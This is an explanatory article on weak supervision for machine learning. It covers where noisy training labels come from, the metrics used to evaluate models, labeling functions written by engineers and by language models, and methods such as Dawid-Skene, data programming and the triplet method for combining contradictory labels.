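# Weak supervision and training-data quality: how contradictory labels and engineer-written rules affect deployed models

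## Where training labels come from and how they go wrong

Weak supervision means training machine-learning models on labels from cheap, imperfect sources instead of labels that a competent person has checked. A label is the answer that a model is trained to reproduce for a given example. The sources include engineers' rules, databases, older models, crowd workers and user behavior. They leave some examples unlabeled and contradict each other on others, and a model can learn their mistakes along with their correct answers.

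The general method behind this is supervised learning. A program receives many inputs with their labels and adjusts its internal numbers until it can produce the label from the input alone. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses pictures labeled "cat" or "dog" as an example. When the labels are categories like these, the task is called classification.

Engineers usually divide their labeled examples into three parts. The model learns from the training set. Engineers use a held-out validation set to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They use the test set for neither purpose and keep it out of training, so it can stand in for new inputs. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) used 9,003 questions for training, 1,000 for validation and 3,080 for testing from BANKING77, a public collection of customers'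 questions to an online bank. Once deployed, the model answers real users, whose questions arrive without labels. Only the training labels shape the model directly, but wrong validation labels may lead engineers to pick a worse version, and wrong test labels may lead them to report an inaccurate score.

### One question and three sources

Suppose a user asks a voice assistant, "how tall is the president of the united states?" *Overton* (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2020), a paper on an Apple system for building and monitoring machine-learning products, breaks this question into several tasks. The software has to find the names in the sentence, match them to database entries, work out what the user wants to know (the intent, here a height), decide whose height it is, and choose how to display the answer. It can get any one of these wrong while getting the others right.

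Their sample training record for the question holds labels from three sources: "weak1", "weak2" and a crowd of annotators.

| Source | Intent | What the question is about |
|---|---|---|
| weak1 | President | U.S. state |
| weak2 | Height | President (the title) |
| crowd | Height | United States |

Two of the three sources agree on the question's intent, and they are right. All three give different subjects, and by Ré and colleagues' own description all three are wrong, because the question is about the person who holds the office, whom the user never names. It is unclear whether the researchers meant their sample to show this. Taking the majority answer would give the correct intent here but could not give the correct subject.

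The president question would get a third intent in another product. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, studied a smartwatch assistant for elderly and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. Its list of skills has no entry for heights, so the question would fall under "knowledge search". That label is correct for the watch, but a product that needs to know which fact to look up couldn't use it. Some sources contradict each other only because their labels come from different lists.

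Since Apple's engineers wrote their example, Apple has introduced a new Siri AI that runs on a large language model, a model trained on huge amounts of text to produce text (Viticci, 2026, *iOS and iPadOS 27*). Separate intent classifiers are still useful where speed and cost matter. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared a small classifier trained on labeled questions with the language model Claude Haiku, which was given only the list of intents. The classifier was right on 95.9% of questions about air travel and Haiku on 84.1%, but they tied on a broader set with 150 intents. The classifier took 2.4 milliseconds per question, while Haiku took roughly a second.

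### What each kind of source is good and bad at

Annotators can use context and common sense, so a hand-checked label (one that a competent person has confirmed) serves as the standard of correctness. But annotators are slow and expensive, they vary in skill, and even careful ones disagree. Schneider and colleagues had three of their researchers each label the same 350 utterances from the smartwatch. Their agreement was 0.76, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They worked from transcripts, without the rest of the conversation, and they concede that their labels are educated guesses about what the speakers wanted.

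In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) found questionable labels in a hand-labeled dataset. The question "how many days processing new card?" was under the intent for contactless payments that do not work. Two nearly identical questions about how long a new card takes to come had different labels, "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate". The paper's two automatic methods flagged more than 1,400 of the 10,003 training questions (14%) as possible errors, but nobody had yet checked them by hand. Where two of the 77 intents overlap, the problem may be the list of intents rather than the labeling.

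An engineer who writes the rule "if the question contains 'how tall', label it Height" can label a million questions in minutes and correct all the labels by editing one line. But a rule misses questions that don't fit its pattern, such as "What is the president's height?", and can mislabel ones that do, such as "Do you know how tall tales begin?"

Labels can come from facts already collected in a database. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that looked for mentions of married couples in news articles by checking names against DBpedia, a public database with facts about people. This method gives no label to couples missing from the database, and it can mislabel articles that mention two spouses together but not their marriage.

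Labels can also come from other models, including ones built for a related task. The same survey reports that engineers at Google used an existing topic model to throw out pages irrelevant to the products they wanted to classify. Language models are now common labelers too. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites studies in which they matched or beat crowd workers on many fairly objective tasks, such as picking names out of text, but also notes recurring errors, for instance when the number of categories grows. Different models may also make different errors, so a researcher who picks one as a labeler is, as *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) puts it, choosing a particular error profile.

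Users give unpaid feedback on the tasks they use a product for when they click, rephrase, complain or give up. They rarely judge whether an answer was correct for everybody. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The remark helps that user, but marking the first recipe as wrong would create a misleading label for a model that serves everyone else. The researchers had a language model sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to all users with the same question.

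How useful this part of the feedback is remains disputed. The larger of the two models that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested repaired 89% of the faults in real conversations when given the feedback, and 70% without it. However, a second model did the scoring, and its judgments on those conversations agreed only weakly with a human check. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on such feedback raised scores on one benchmark but not on a harder one. These results can both be true, because using a complaint to revise one answer is easier than using it to train a model.

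### Missing, contradictory and wrong labels

A label is missing when a source provides no label for an example, because a rule did not match, a database had no entry, or an annotator overlooked something. An example can also be only partly labeled. A user who says "call Anna and turn the volume up" has two intents, and an annotator may record only one. *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them* (2022) classifies this as partial labeling.

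Labels are contradictory when sources label the same example in ways that cannot all be right, as in the table above. Near-copies of a question with different labels, like the two about the new card, affect a model in much the same way. An engineer can list contradictions without knowing the correct labels, and each one means that some source erred or that the categories overlap.

A wrong label may not look unusual. Several sources can agree and all be wrong, particularly if some of them work the same way, such as two rules that search for the same keyword. Finding the error requires a person to check the label, or some indirect evidence that it should be checked.

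### Random and systematic error

Wrong labels differ in how they spread over the data. A random error is unrelated to anything in the example except its true class. Imagine an annotator who knows perfectly well that the president question asks for a height, but whose finger slips once in fifty questions and hits the button for Weather. The slip could have happened on any other question about heights. In symbols,

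P(wrong label | input, true class) = P(wrong label | true class).

Label errors are random if, among examples of the same true class, the chance of a wrong label does not depend on the input. In the simplest theoretical case, which Diochnos describes as random classification noise, every label flips with the same probability, below one half. Errors can still be random in this sense when their rates differ between classes.

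A systematic error recurs wherever an example has some recognizable property. For instance, a rule that assigns the intent President to every question containing the word "president" mislabels "how tall is the president", "how old is the president" and every similar question in the same way.

The overall error rate doesn't show whether wrong labels are scattered or concentrated in one topic. Suppose 200 of 10,000 training labels, or 2%, are wrong. If they were all random slips, any batch of 200 questions would contain about four wrong labels. If the rule caused them by mislabeling every question that mentions a president, and there are exactly 200 such questions, then the other 9,800 labels are correct, but a model trained on this data gets only wrong answers about presidents.

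Real label sources produce both random and systematic errors, and papers distinguish the two differently. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) separates crowd workers' random slips from their errors on examples that are hard for anyone, and treats the latter as a case where error depends on the input. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) counts ambiguity in the text among the causes of random error. Under the definition above, an error that recurs on a recognizable kind of ambiguous question is systematic, even if the annotators did their best. Automatic labelers also tend to make systematic errors. Schneider and colleagues found that when their models confused one skill with another, the mistakes clustered around closely related skills, such as daily news and knowledge search.

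### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Reports on model performance often give four numbers. Suppose engineers test the assistant on 1,000 questions with hand-checked labels, and 50 of the questions ask for a height. The counts below are invented.

| | Asks for a height | Asks for something else |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers Height | 30 | 10 |
| Model answers another intent | 20 | 940 |

Accuracy is the share of all questions on which the model is right about whether the user wants a height: (30 + 940) / 1,000, or 97%. Precision is the share of its Height answers that are correct, 30 out of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of the real height questions that it found, 30 out of 50, or 60%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that stays low if either of them is low:

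F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

A model that never answered Height would have 95% accuracy and zero recall, so the 97% is less impressive than it sounds. Accuracy is misleading whenever one class is rare, and precision or recall can also mislead on its own. Schneider and colleagues asked a small language model, Qwen 3.5, whether speech that reached the smartwatch was meant for the assistant. After seeing a few examples, it caught 99.3% of the real requests, but only 34.7% of what it marked as requests were real, so a watch with that filter would keep responding to the television.

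When there are many classes, researchers often report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. In the air-travel data that Rodrigues and Vas used, about 71% of test questions have the same intent, a request for flights. Their trained neural classifier had slightly higher accuracy than a much simpler one based on word counts (95.9% against 95.2%) but a lower macro-F1 (63.1 against 68.0). Which classifier is better depends on how much the rare intents matter.

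Each of these measures compares the model's answers with the labels in the test set, so errors in those labels make the measures less accurate. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets.

### Why engineers began to write labels as programs

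Teams use programs to label training data partly because large models need large training sets, and many teams lack the time and money to pay people to label each example. Programs also help with privacy, because users' questions can be personal and a program can label them without an annotator reading each one. In the longer 2019 version of their paper, Ré and colleagues mention production systems with no conventional hand-labeled training data. Those teams still checked their validation data by hand, which takes far fewer examples.

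Before a new feature launches, no user has asked the kind of question it handles, so there is nothing to label, and engineers may have to invent examples as well as labels. An existing classifier doesn't help because it cannot output a label it was never given. Rodrigues and Vas trained one on 75 intents and tested it on 75 others, where it scored 0%. Claude Haiku, given only the names of the new intents, scored 93.9%. A team with a new feature can therefore use a language model directly, if the delay is acceptable, or use one to label training data for a faster model.

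A labeling function is a small program that either labels an example or abstains. Researchers who work with these programs often use the term "programmatic weak supervision", because "weak supervision" alone has wider meanings. Zhang and colleagues note in *Stronger Than You Think* that other researchers, particularly in computer vision, apply the term to many ways of learning from indirect or noisy labels. The paper on OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper, for example, uses "weak supervision" in its title to mean training on transcripts that already accompanied audio on the internet.

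## Labels written as rules by engineers

A labeling function can contain any code, so it can search for a word, query a database or call another model. Researchers call its labels votes because several functions may label the same example.

Suppose the engineers behind the voice assistant only want to know whether a question asks for a height. They might write these four functions:

```
keyword(question):
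    if question contains "how tall" or "height": return HEIGHT
    otherwise: abstain

database(question):
    thing = database entry for the name in the question
    if thing is a mountain or a tower: return HEIGHT
    if thing is a song, a city or a company: return OTHER
    otherwise: abstain

old_model(question):
    intent, confidence = previous classifier(question)
    if intent is Weather, Music or Timer and confidence > 0.9: return OTHER
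    otherwise: abstain

language_model(question):
    answer = ask the model "Does this question ask how tall something is?
                            Answer yes, no or unsure."
    if answer is yes: return HEIGHT
    if answer is no: return OTHER
    otherwise: abstain
```

The table shows invented votes on ten questions, where H means HEIGHT, O means OTHER, a dash is an abstention and an asterisk marks a wrong vote. The old model has no Height intent, so it can only rule out HEIGHT for a question. This product treats elevation as a separate intent, which the engineers forgot to mention in their prompt.

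| Question | Correct | Keyword | Database | Old model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| how tall is the president of the united states | H | H | – | – | H |
| what is the president's height | H | H | – | – | H |
| how tall is mount everest | H | H | H | – | H |
| how high is the eiffel tower | H | – | H | – | H |
| is lebron james over two meters | H | – | – | – | – |
| do you know how tall tales begin | O | H* | – | – | – |
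| how old is the eiffel tower | O | – | H* | – | O |
| will it rain in paris tomorrow | O | – | O | O | O |
| play wuthering heights | O | H* | O | O | O |
| what is the elevation of denver | O | – | O | – | H* |

### Coverage, overlap, conflict and accuracy

Four statistics describe a set of labeling functions, and Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ScriptoriumWS*, use all of them. For a single function they are:

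- coverage: the share of all examples on which it votes
- overlap: the share of all examples on which it votes and at least one other function does too
- conflict: the share of all examples on which it votes and at least one other function votes differently
- accuracy: the share of its votes that are correct

| Function | Coverage | Overlap | Conflict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 50% | 40% | 10% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
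| Database | 60% | 60% | 30% | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Old model | 20% | 20% | 10% | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Language model | 80% | 80% | 30% | 7 of 8 (88%) |

Together the functions cover nine of the ten questions and contradict each other on three.

An engineer can compute coverage, overlap and conflict on millions of examples without a single hand-checked label, because they depend only on the votes. Accuracy also needs the column of correct labels. (Some methods for combining votes estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement, but only by making assumptions about how the functions err.)

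Labeling functions can be wrong without conflicting. When two functions disagree about whether a question asks for a height, one of them must be wrong, but no function contradicts the keyword function when it mislabels the question about tall tales. *GLEAN* (2026) reports a real case from a task where a program checks statements against tables. A small set of rules covered 11.9% of 1,000 examples with no conflict, but only half of its labels were correct. When the researchers added more rules and tried them on 300 examples, coverage rose to 25.7% and conflict to 40%. Agreement with the correct labels also rose, to 70%, so an engineer who judged the rules by conflict alone would have kept the worse set.

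### How rules go wrong

The keyword function mislabels "play wuthering heights" because it matches letters and ignores context. Requiring the whole word "height" would correct that label but not the one on the question about tall tales, and every stricter pattern risks missing some real questions about heights.

Rules that use no keywords can have the same problem. *Characterizing Online Criticism of Partisan News Media Using Weakly Supervised Learning* (Shivaram, Bilgic and colleagues, 2024) aims to find tweets that criticize a news outlet. One of its labeling functions infers a user's politics from the accounts they follow and the news they share, then labels their tweets about outlets on the other side as critical. This is often a good guess, but it mislabels every tweet in which a liberal approvingly shares a Fox News story, which is a systematic error as described in the previous section.

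Rules also give no label to phrasings that nobody thought of, such as the question about LeBron James. People tend to write narrow rules, which are accurate but label few examples. In one collection of text messages that Huang and colleagues used, 73 human-written functions for spotting spam were right 97.3% of the time on average, but each covered only 0.7% of the messages. Together they covered 40.5%.

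Keyword rules can't label examples that contain none of their keywords. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Yelp review complaining that a business is closed to the public although its storefront gives opening hours. The review is plainly negative, but it contains no term like "terrible" or "rude staff", and every rule from two earlier automatic systems abstained.

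A model trained on the rules' labels can sometimes label examples that the rules miss. Shivaram and colleagues' keyword rules covered 30% of tweets, and their rules about users covered 26%. Together the rules covered 48%, with an F1 of 89%, and a classifier trained on their labels covered every tweet with an F1 of 84%. Both scores probably overstate the method's performance, because the researchers tested on equal numbers of critical and uncritical tweets, though only about 10% of tweets in their data were critical. They also used their own labeling functions to find some of the test tweets.

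A third kind of failure occurs when engineers write several functions based on the same idea. If they added three more functions that search for "height" in slightly different ways, the four keyword functions would outvote the other three sources on "play wuthering heights". Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2019) saw users of Snorkel, a Stanford system for writing and combining labeling functions, write near-identical text patterns or consult databases with overlapping contents.

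They also give an extreme example. Suppose five functions always vote the same way and are right 50% of the time, while five others make independent errors and are right 99% of the time. A method that assumes all ten are independent will estimate the first five's accuracy at 100% and the other five's at 50%. It treats the first five's agreement with each other as evidence of accuracy, and it underestimates the other five because they match the first five only half the time.

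Language models make it easy to create near-copies of the same rule. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026), researchers labeled hospital discharge notes with 15 lookups of diagnosis codes, 8 text patterns and 96 votes from language models. The model votes come from three variants of the same extraction, each applied to 32 items per note. If all three variants misread a sentence the same way, they give three wrong votes, which might look like strong evidence.

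Engineers can tune rules too closely to a small development set, the hand-checked examples they look at while writing the rules. A rule that is right 70% of the time and applies to only four of those examples has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of getting all four right. An engineer who tries ten such rules should expect two or three to look perfect.

A set of labeled examples can also be too small to produce good rules. Lam and colleagues traced most of their system's wrong labels to this problem. For comments about finance, the system built 60 labeling functions from 87 labeled examples. One comment thanked Google and Facebook stocks for "a nice reversal" and should have been labeled positive, but most of the functions abstained or voted neutral.

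### Google's Snorkel DryBell

Large companies already own many resources that can serve as labeling functions. *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google adapted Snorkel to use them. The researchers tested the adapted system on three classification tasks: finding content on a certain topic, finding references to a category of products, and detecting certain events on two Google platforms as they happened.

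For the topic task, one developer wrote ten labeling functions and ran them on 684,000 unlabeled examples. Some used simple rules about web addresses. Others used Google's tools for finding names in text, or an internal topic model that was too coarse to identify the topic but could rule content out. The paper gives the example of a classifier for celebrity content, where a function labels a text "not celebrity" if Google's name-finding model finds no person in it.

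The product task began when Google widened the category to include accessories and parts, which made old "not in this category" labels unreliable. A developer wrote eight functions to label 6.5 million examples using keywords and the topic model, and used Google's Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts, to translate the keywords into ten languages. The events task used 140 existing models, relationship graphs and hand-written rules.

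Many of these resources could not have run in a live product. Some, such as web crawls and large language-processing models, were too slow or expensive, and some used private data. Labeling functions could still use them because they run before deployment, when nobody is waiting for an answer. Google ran the slow functions on stored examples and combined their votes into training labels. It then trained a separate model to predict those labels from inexpensive, immediately available information, and deployed only that model.

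Much of the benefit came from functions that relied on such resources. When the researchers removed them, leaving only pattern-matching rules, the resulting models scored 86% (topics) and 63% (products) of the F1 of a baseline model trained directly on the hand-labeled development set. With all the functions, the models scored 117.5% and 105.2%. Bach and colleagues report an average gain over the baseline of 11.5%. They publish only relative scores for these two tasks, so readers cannot tell how good the classifiers were in absolute terms.

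On the topic task, the team needed about 80,000 hand-labeled examples to match the weakly supervised model, and a model trained on 175,000 beat it by 4.6 F1 points. On the product task, matching it took only about 12,000 hand-labeled examples, and a model trained on 50,000 beat it by 5.1 points. The 12,000 figure is puzzling because the weakly supervised model also beat a baseline trained on about 14,000. The method therefore saved a great deal of hand labeling but did not beat a large hand-labeled set. It also required some hand labeling, including about 11,000 examples for development and another 11,000 for testing on the topic task.

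### How quickly can people learn to write rules?

Google's developers knew their company's data and tools. Ratner and colleagues tested whether newcomers could also write useful labeling functions. They ran a two-day workshop for 15 researchers, chosen from 33 applications. Most had little or no experience with Snorkel, and some had barely used machine learning, but all could program in Python.

The task was to find mentions of married couples in news articles. Participants spent seven hours on instruction and practice, including two and a half hours writing functions. For comparison, Ratner and colleagues trained models on random sets of 2,500 labels from crowd workers, about as many as one person could produce in seven hours at ten seconds per label.

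The participants' models had an average F1 of 30.4, against 20.9 for the models trained on hand labels. Of the 14 participants whose scores the paper reports, 8 matched or beat hand labeling. Scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7. Participants wrote a median of ten functions, and the median function was two lines long.

Participants with the lowest scores tended to write rules that rarely assigned the label "not a couple". Words that suggest a marriage, such as "wife" or "wedding", are easier to think of than words that suggest its absence. The highest-scoring participants each wrote one or two broad rules for negatives and several fairly accurate ones for positives.

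This is decent evidence that writing rules can be a better use of a programmer's day than labeling. However, the study was small, its participants had applied to learn the system, and other people did the hand labeling. Skill also mattered. The researchers' own 11 functions for the same task produced a model with an F1 of 54.2, the same as a model trained on the full hand-labeled set of about 22,000 examples.

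### Rules written by language models

Researchers tried to automate rule writing before language models could write code. Snuba, a 2018 system covered in Zhang and colleagues' survey of programmatic weak supervision, trained many small classifiers on a few labeled examples and used them as labeling functions. In other systems, people reviewed candidate rules and judged whether each was useful.

In a 2023 workshop paper that went online in 2025, Huang and colleagues had Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, write the functions instead. The table compares the average human-written function with the average function Codex wrote from a prompt containing only a basic description of the task.

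| Task | Human coverage | Human accuracy | Codex coverage | Codex accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 23.6% | 69.9% | 89.4% | 59.5% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 18.3% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 73.6% |
| Spam in text messages | 0.7% | 97.3% | 81.5% | 89.7% |
| Spam on YouTube | 17.0% | 82.6% | 59.2% | 64.6% |
| Married couples | 4.2% | 58.6% | 100% | 80.7% |
| News topics (AG News) | 10.3% | 81.7% | 30.5% | 56.5% |

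Codex's functions covered far more examples on every task, but were less accurate on four of the six. Their higher accuracy on the married-couples task is weak evidence that they were better. Only about 8% of the candidate pairs in Ratner and colleagues' data for that task were couples, so a function that always answered "no" would be about 92% accurate.

One of the generated functions covers every YouTube comment because it never abstains, although the prompt explicitly allowed it to. It labels any comment containing "subscribe", "like", "share", "comment" or "watch" as spam and every other comment as genuine, so it labels "I like this song" as spam.

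Newer systems generate many candidates and throw most of them away. Lam and colleagues' system, EXPONA, starts with three kinds of function: keyword rules written by GPT-4.1, small classifiers based on word counts, and small classifiers based on a language model's numerical representation of the text. Only the first kind is really written by a language model. Both kinds of classifier abstain when their confidence is below a threshold, which EXPONA chooses by maximizing

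(1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage).

Setting β to 0.1 gives precision much more weight than coverage. EXPONA then measures each function's accuracy on the small labeled set and discards those below 90% of the best in their category. A looser test across all three categories removes any remaining weak functions. If a category has too few left, EXPONA generates more.

Across eleven datasets, EXPONA's labeling functions covered 98.9% of examples on average, compared with 78.6% to 95.1% for the earlier automatic systems. On a dataset of requests to voice assistants, increasing the number of functions from 20 to 40 per category raised coverage but lowered the quality of the combined labels.

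*EvoPool* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to revise a set of labeling rules over several rounds. One agent proposes rules for every class. A second writes new rules for the classes where the existing ones do worst on a hand-checked validation set, and a third broadens rules that are precise but rarely apply. After each round, a fixed program removes rules that are too imprecise, apply too rarely or label nearly the same examples as an existing rule. It also drops a new rule if the set scores better without it. On ChemProt, a task about how chemicals and proteins interact, these tests rejected roughly 40–65% of the second agent's rules and 70–95% of the third's.

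Xu and colleagues report that their system beats human-written rules on three of four tasks. But its main scores also depend on a combining method that reads the text itself and learns from the validation labels. The paper's separate results for a simple majority vote of the rules make a fairer comparison. The F1 columns below show macro-F1, and accuracy counts only the examples the rules covered.

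| Task | Human rules, F1 | EvoPool majority vote, F1 | EvoPool with text, F1 | EvoPool rules' coverage | EvoPool rules' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 66.1 | 67.9 | 86.4 | 85.5% | 74.0% |
| ChemProt | 47.2 | 47.9 | 58.3 | 95.6% | 60.1% |
| BANKING77 | 30.4 | 29.7 | 70.2 | 40.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude9 (legal clauses) | 55.5 | 36.5 | not used | 98.4% | 80.7% |

If the researchers also scored the human rules by majority vote, as they did for the earlier automatic systems, then the machine-written rules were about as good as the human ones on three tasks and much worse on the fourth. They would still be useful, because experts are expensive and the ChemProt rules cost as little as $0.21 to generate. But most of the reported advantage over people would come from the method used to combine the rules. The rules did improve that method's results on ChemProt, where a classifier scored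 46.4 using only the text and 58.3 when it also had the rules' votes.

The validation set is also a weak point, because the system uses it both to select rules and to fit the method that combines them. On BANKING77, the system's labels were 90.0% accurate on the validation questions but 71.3% on the test questions.

Once written, such rules are ordinary code and cost almost nothing to run. Xu and colleagues estimate that their rules could label 100,000 ChemProt examples in 17 seconds, while GPT-4o-mini would take 22 hours and cost $2.95. The 22-hour estimate is based on sending one request at a time. Companies would send many at once, so the time gap in practice is much smaller.

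Other researchers give up some of this speed for flexibility. In *RLIE* (2025), language models write rules in plain English and decide for each example whether a rule applies and which label it supports. Rules like these could handle the Yelp review about the closed business, but a model has to evaluate every rule on every example. *DALL* (2026) keeps people in charge and uses language models to help them correct labels and refine their functions, on the grounds that fully automatic labeling is often unreliable.

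## Combining sources that contradict each other

After the labeling functions vote, engineers need one label per example to train on. A label model combines the votes on each example into a single label or probability.

The simplest label model is majority vote, which picks the label with the most votes and ignores abstentions. It correctly labels six of the ten questions in the previous section's table. It gets the question about tall tales wrong, ties on the age of the Eiffel Tower and the elevation of Denver, and can't label the one about LeBron James. Software often breaks ties at random.

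Majority vote counts every vote equally, which makes sense if the sources are about equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a language model is right 90% of the time about whether a question asks for a height, a database lookup 70% and a keyword rule 60%. All three vote on every question, and half of the questions ask for a height. If the language model votes yes on a question and the other two vote no, the majority label is no.

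### Weighing votes by accuracy

If the three sources err independently, engineers can multiply the probabilities of each source voting as it did. Errors are independent if, once you know the correct answer, learning that one source is wrong doesn't help you predict whether another is wrong.

- If the correct answer is yes, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108.
- If the correct answer is no, the chance is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042.

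The probability of yes is therefore 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.042), or 72%, so majority vote probably gave the wrong answer.

The same calculation can be written as a weighted vote. Each source's weight is its log-odds, ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), which is 2.20 for the language model, 0.85 for the database and 0.41 for the keyword rule. Adding the yes votes and subtracting the no votes gives 2.20 − 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.94, which converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.94), again 72%.

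The language model has more weight than the other two sources combined, so the weighted vote always matches its label and is right 90% of the time, compared with 83% for majority vote. The two weaker sources still affect the probability that the label is correct, which is 97% when all three sources agree and 72% when both weaker sources disagree with the language model.

This version assumes that both answers are equally common and that each source is equally accurate on both. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a formula that drops both assumptions. If only 5% of questions ask for a height, the three votes above give a 12% probability of yes instead of 72%. A source can also have different weights for yes and no. For example, a rule that votes yes on half of the height questions and on only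 1% of the others should add 3.91 when it votes yes but subtract 0.68 when it votes no.

### Dawid-Skene: estimating accuracy and labels in turn

Engineers usually don't know how accurate their sources are. If they knew the correct labels, they could measure accuracy, and if they knew the accuracies, they could work out the probable labels. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way around this problem, which starts from a rough guess and alternates between two steps:

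1. Treat the current labels as correct and estimate each source's error rates from them.
2. Treat those error rates as correct and recompute the probability of each label.

The method repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing. From the second round on, the labels are probabilities, so a question with a 72% probability of yes counts as 0.72 of a yes and 0.28 of a no.

A simplified version estimates one accuracy per source over many questions, with the majority vote as the first guess at each answer. The language model agrees with the majority on 85% of questions, the database on 81% and the keyword rule on 73%. These estimates are too high for the weaker sources, because their votes helped to choose the labels. In the first round, the estimates give the disputed question a 33% probability of yes. This rises to 42% in the second round and 46% in the third, and eventually settles at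 72%.

The full method gives each source a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each answer for each true class. This can show that a source often confuses two particular classes but is reliable on the rest. However, the table grows quickly with the number of classes, and for the 77 intents in BANKING77, each source has 77 × 76 = 5,852 separate numbers to estimate.

Dawid-Skene assumes that sources err independently and that a source's error rates are the same for all examples of a class. It also needs a reasonable first guess, because the two steps can converge to a poor solution. If most sources are worse than chance, it may swap the classes.

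### Data programming: a model of the votes and the hidden label

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, adapted this idea to labeling functions, which abstain often. Their basic model describes each function with two numbers: β, the chance that it votes at all, and α, the chance that its vote is correct. The true label is hidden, and both classes are equally common. The probability of a certain true label together with a certain set of votes is ½ multiplied by one factor per function:

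- βα if the function votes for the true label
- β(1 − α) if it votes for the other label
- 1 − β if it abstains

In the running example, every function always votes, so β is 1. The probability that the true label is yes and the functions cast the three votes above is ½ × 0.108 = 0.054. For no, it is ½ × 0.042 = 0.021. The true label is unknown, so the model adds the two probabilities and predicts this pattern of votes on 7.5% of questions. Data programming adjusts α and β to make the observed votes as probable as possible, then uses the fitted values to compute a probability for each label.

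When there are no dependencies between labeling functions, the data programming model is essentially the same as the one in earlier work on crowd workers. But crowdsourcing research usually involves many workers who each label a few examples, while data programming uses a small number of functions that each label many.

The basic model assumes that functions vote independently given the true label, that each function is equally accurate on all examples, and that an abstention gives no information about the true label. The last assumption is often false. For example, the previous section's keyword function either votes for a height or abstains, so a height is less likely when it abstains, but the model doesn't account for this.

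Ratner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model trained this way improves with more unlabeled examples at the same rate as an ordinarily trained model improves with more labeled ones. One condition is that the text contains no information about the label beyond what the votes contain. This seems unlikely to hold, because engineers train a model on these labels partly in the hope that it will learn from text the rules don't cover. In tests on genomics, pharmacogenomics and news, the method still improved F1 by an average of 2.34 points over labels taken from databases.

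### The triplet method: solving for accuracy directly

The triplet method in *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses short algebra to measure each source's accuracy without any correct labels.

If yes is coded as +1 and no as −1, the product of two sources' votes on the same question is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. We can therefore compute each pair's average product from the votes alone. The language model and the database agree on 66% of questions and disagree on 34%, so their average product is 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32. The average is 0.16 for the language model and the keyword rule, and 0.08 for the database and the keyword rule.

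Now let *a* be the average product of a source's vote and the true label. It equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so it is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for a source that guesses. If two sources err independently, their average product is simply the product of their *a* values. The true label drops out because it is either +1 or −1, and its square is always 1. This gives three equations with three unknowns:

a(language model) × a(database) = 0.32

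a(language model) × a(keyword) = 0.16

a(database) × a(keyword) = 0.08

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives the square of the language model's value. The value is therefore √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. The same steps give 0.4 for the database (70% accuracy) and 0.2 for the keyword rule (60%).

The votes alone cannot show whether the sources are mostly right or mostly wrong. If all three sources reversed every vote, they would agree just as often, so accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60% produce the same agreement rates as 10%, 30% and 40%. Fu and colleagues choose between the two sets of accuracies by assuming that the sources are better than chance on average.

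Sources close to chance also make the estimates unreliable. A source that guesses at random has a value of zero, so the equation for another source would divide by zero. Even the keyword rule, at 60% accuracy, can be a problem in a small dataset. With 100 questions, the average product of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.1, so it could easily be negative. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.01, and a shift of that size in either direction moves the language model's estimated accuracy to 88% or 93%.

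The main advantage of the triplet method is speed, because it solves equations instead of adjusting its estimates over many rounds. Fu and colleagues' software, FlyingSquid, learned its parameters 170 times faster than earlier systems on average, and up to 4,000 times faster on video. Somebody still has to supply or estimate how common each class is.

### When sources share their mistakes

All of these calculations go wrong if sources copy each other. Without the keyword rule, the language model's answer is yes, the database's is no, and the probability of yes is 79%. Suppose an engineer looks up the question in three databases without realizing that two of them are copies of the first. The label model counts three separate no votes, each with a weight of 0.85. The probability of yes drops to 41%, so the label changes from yes to no even though the copies add no new evidence.

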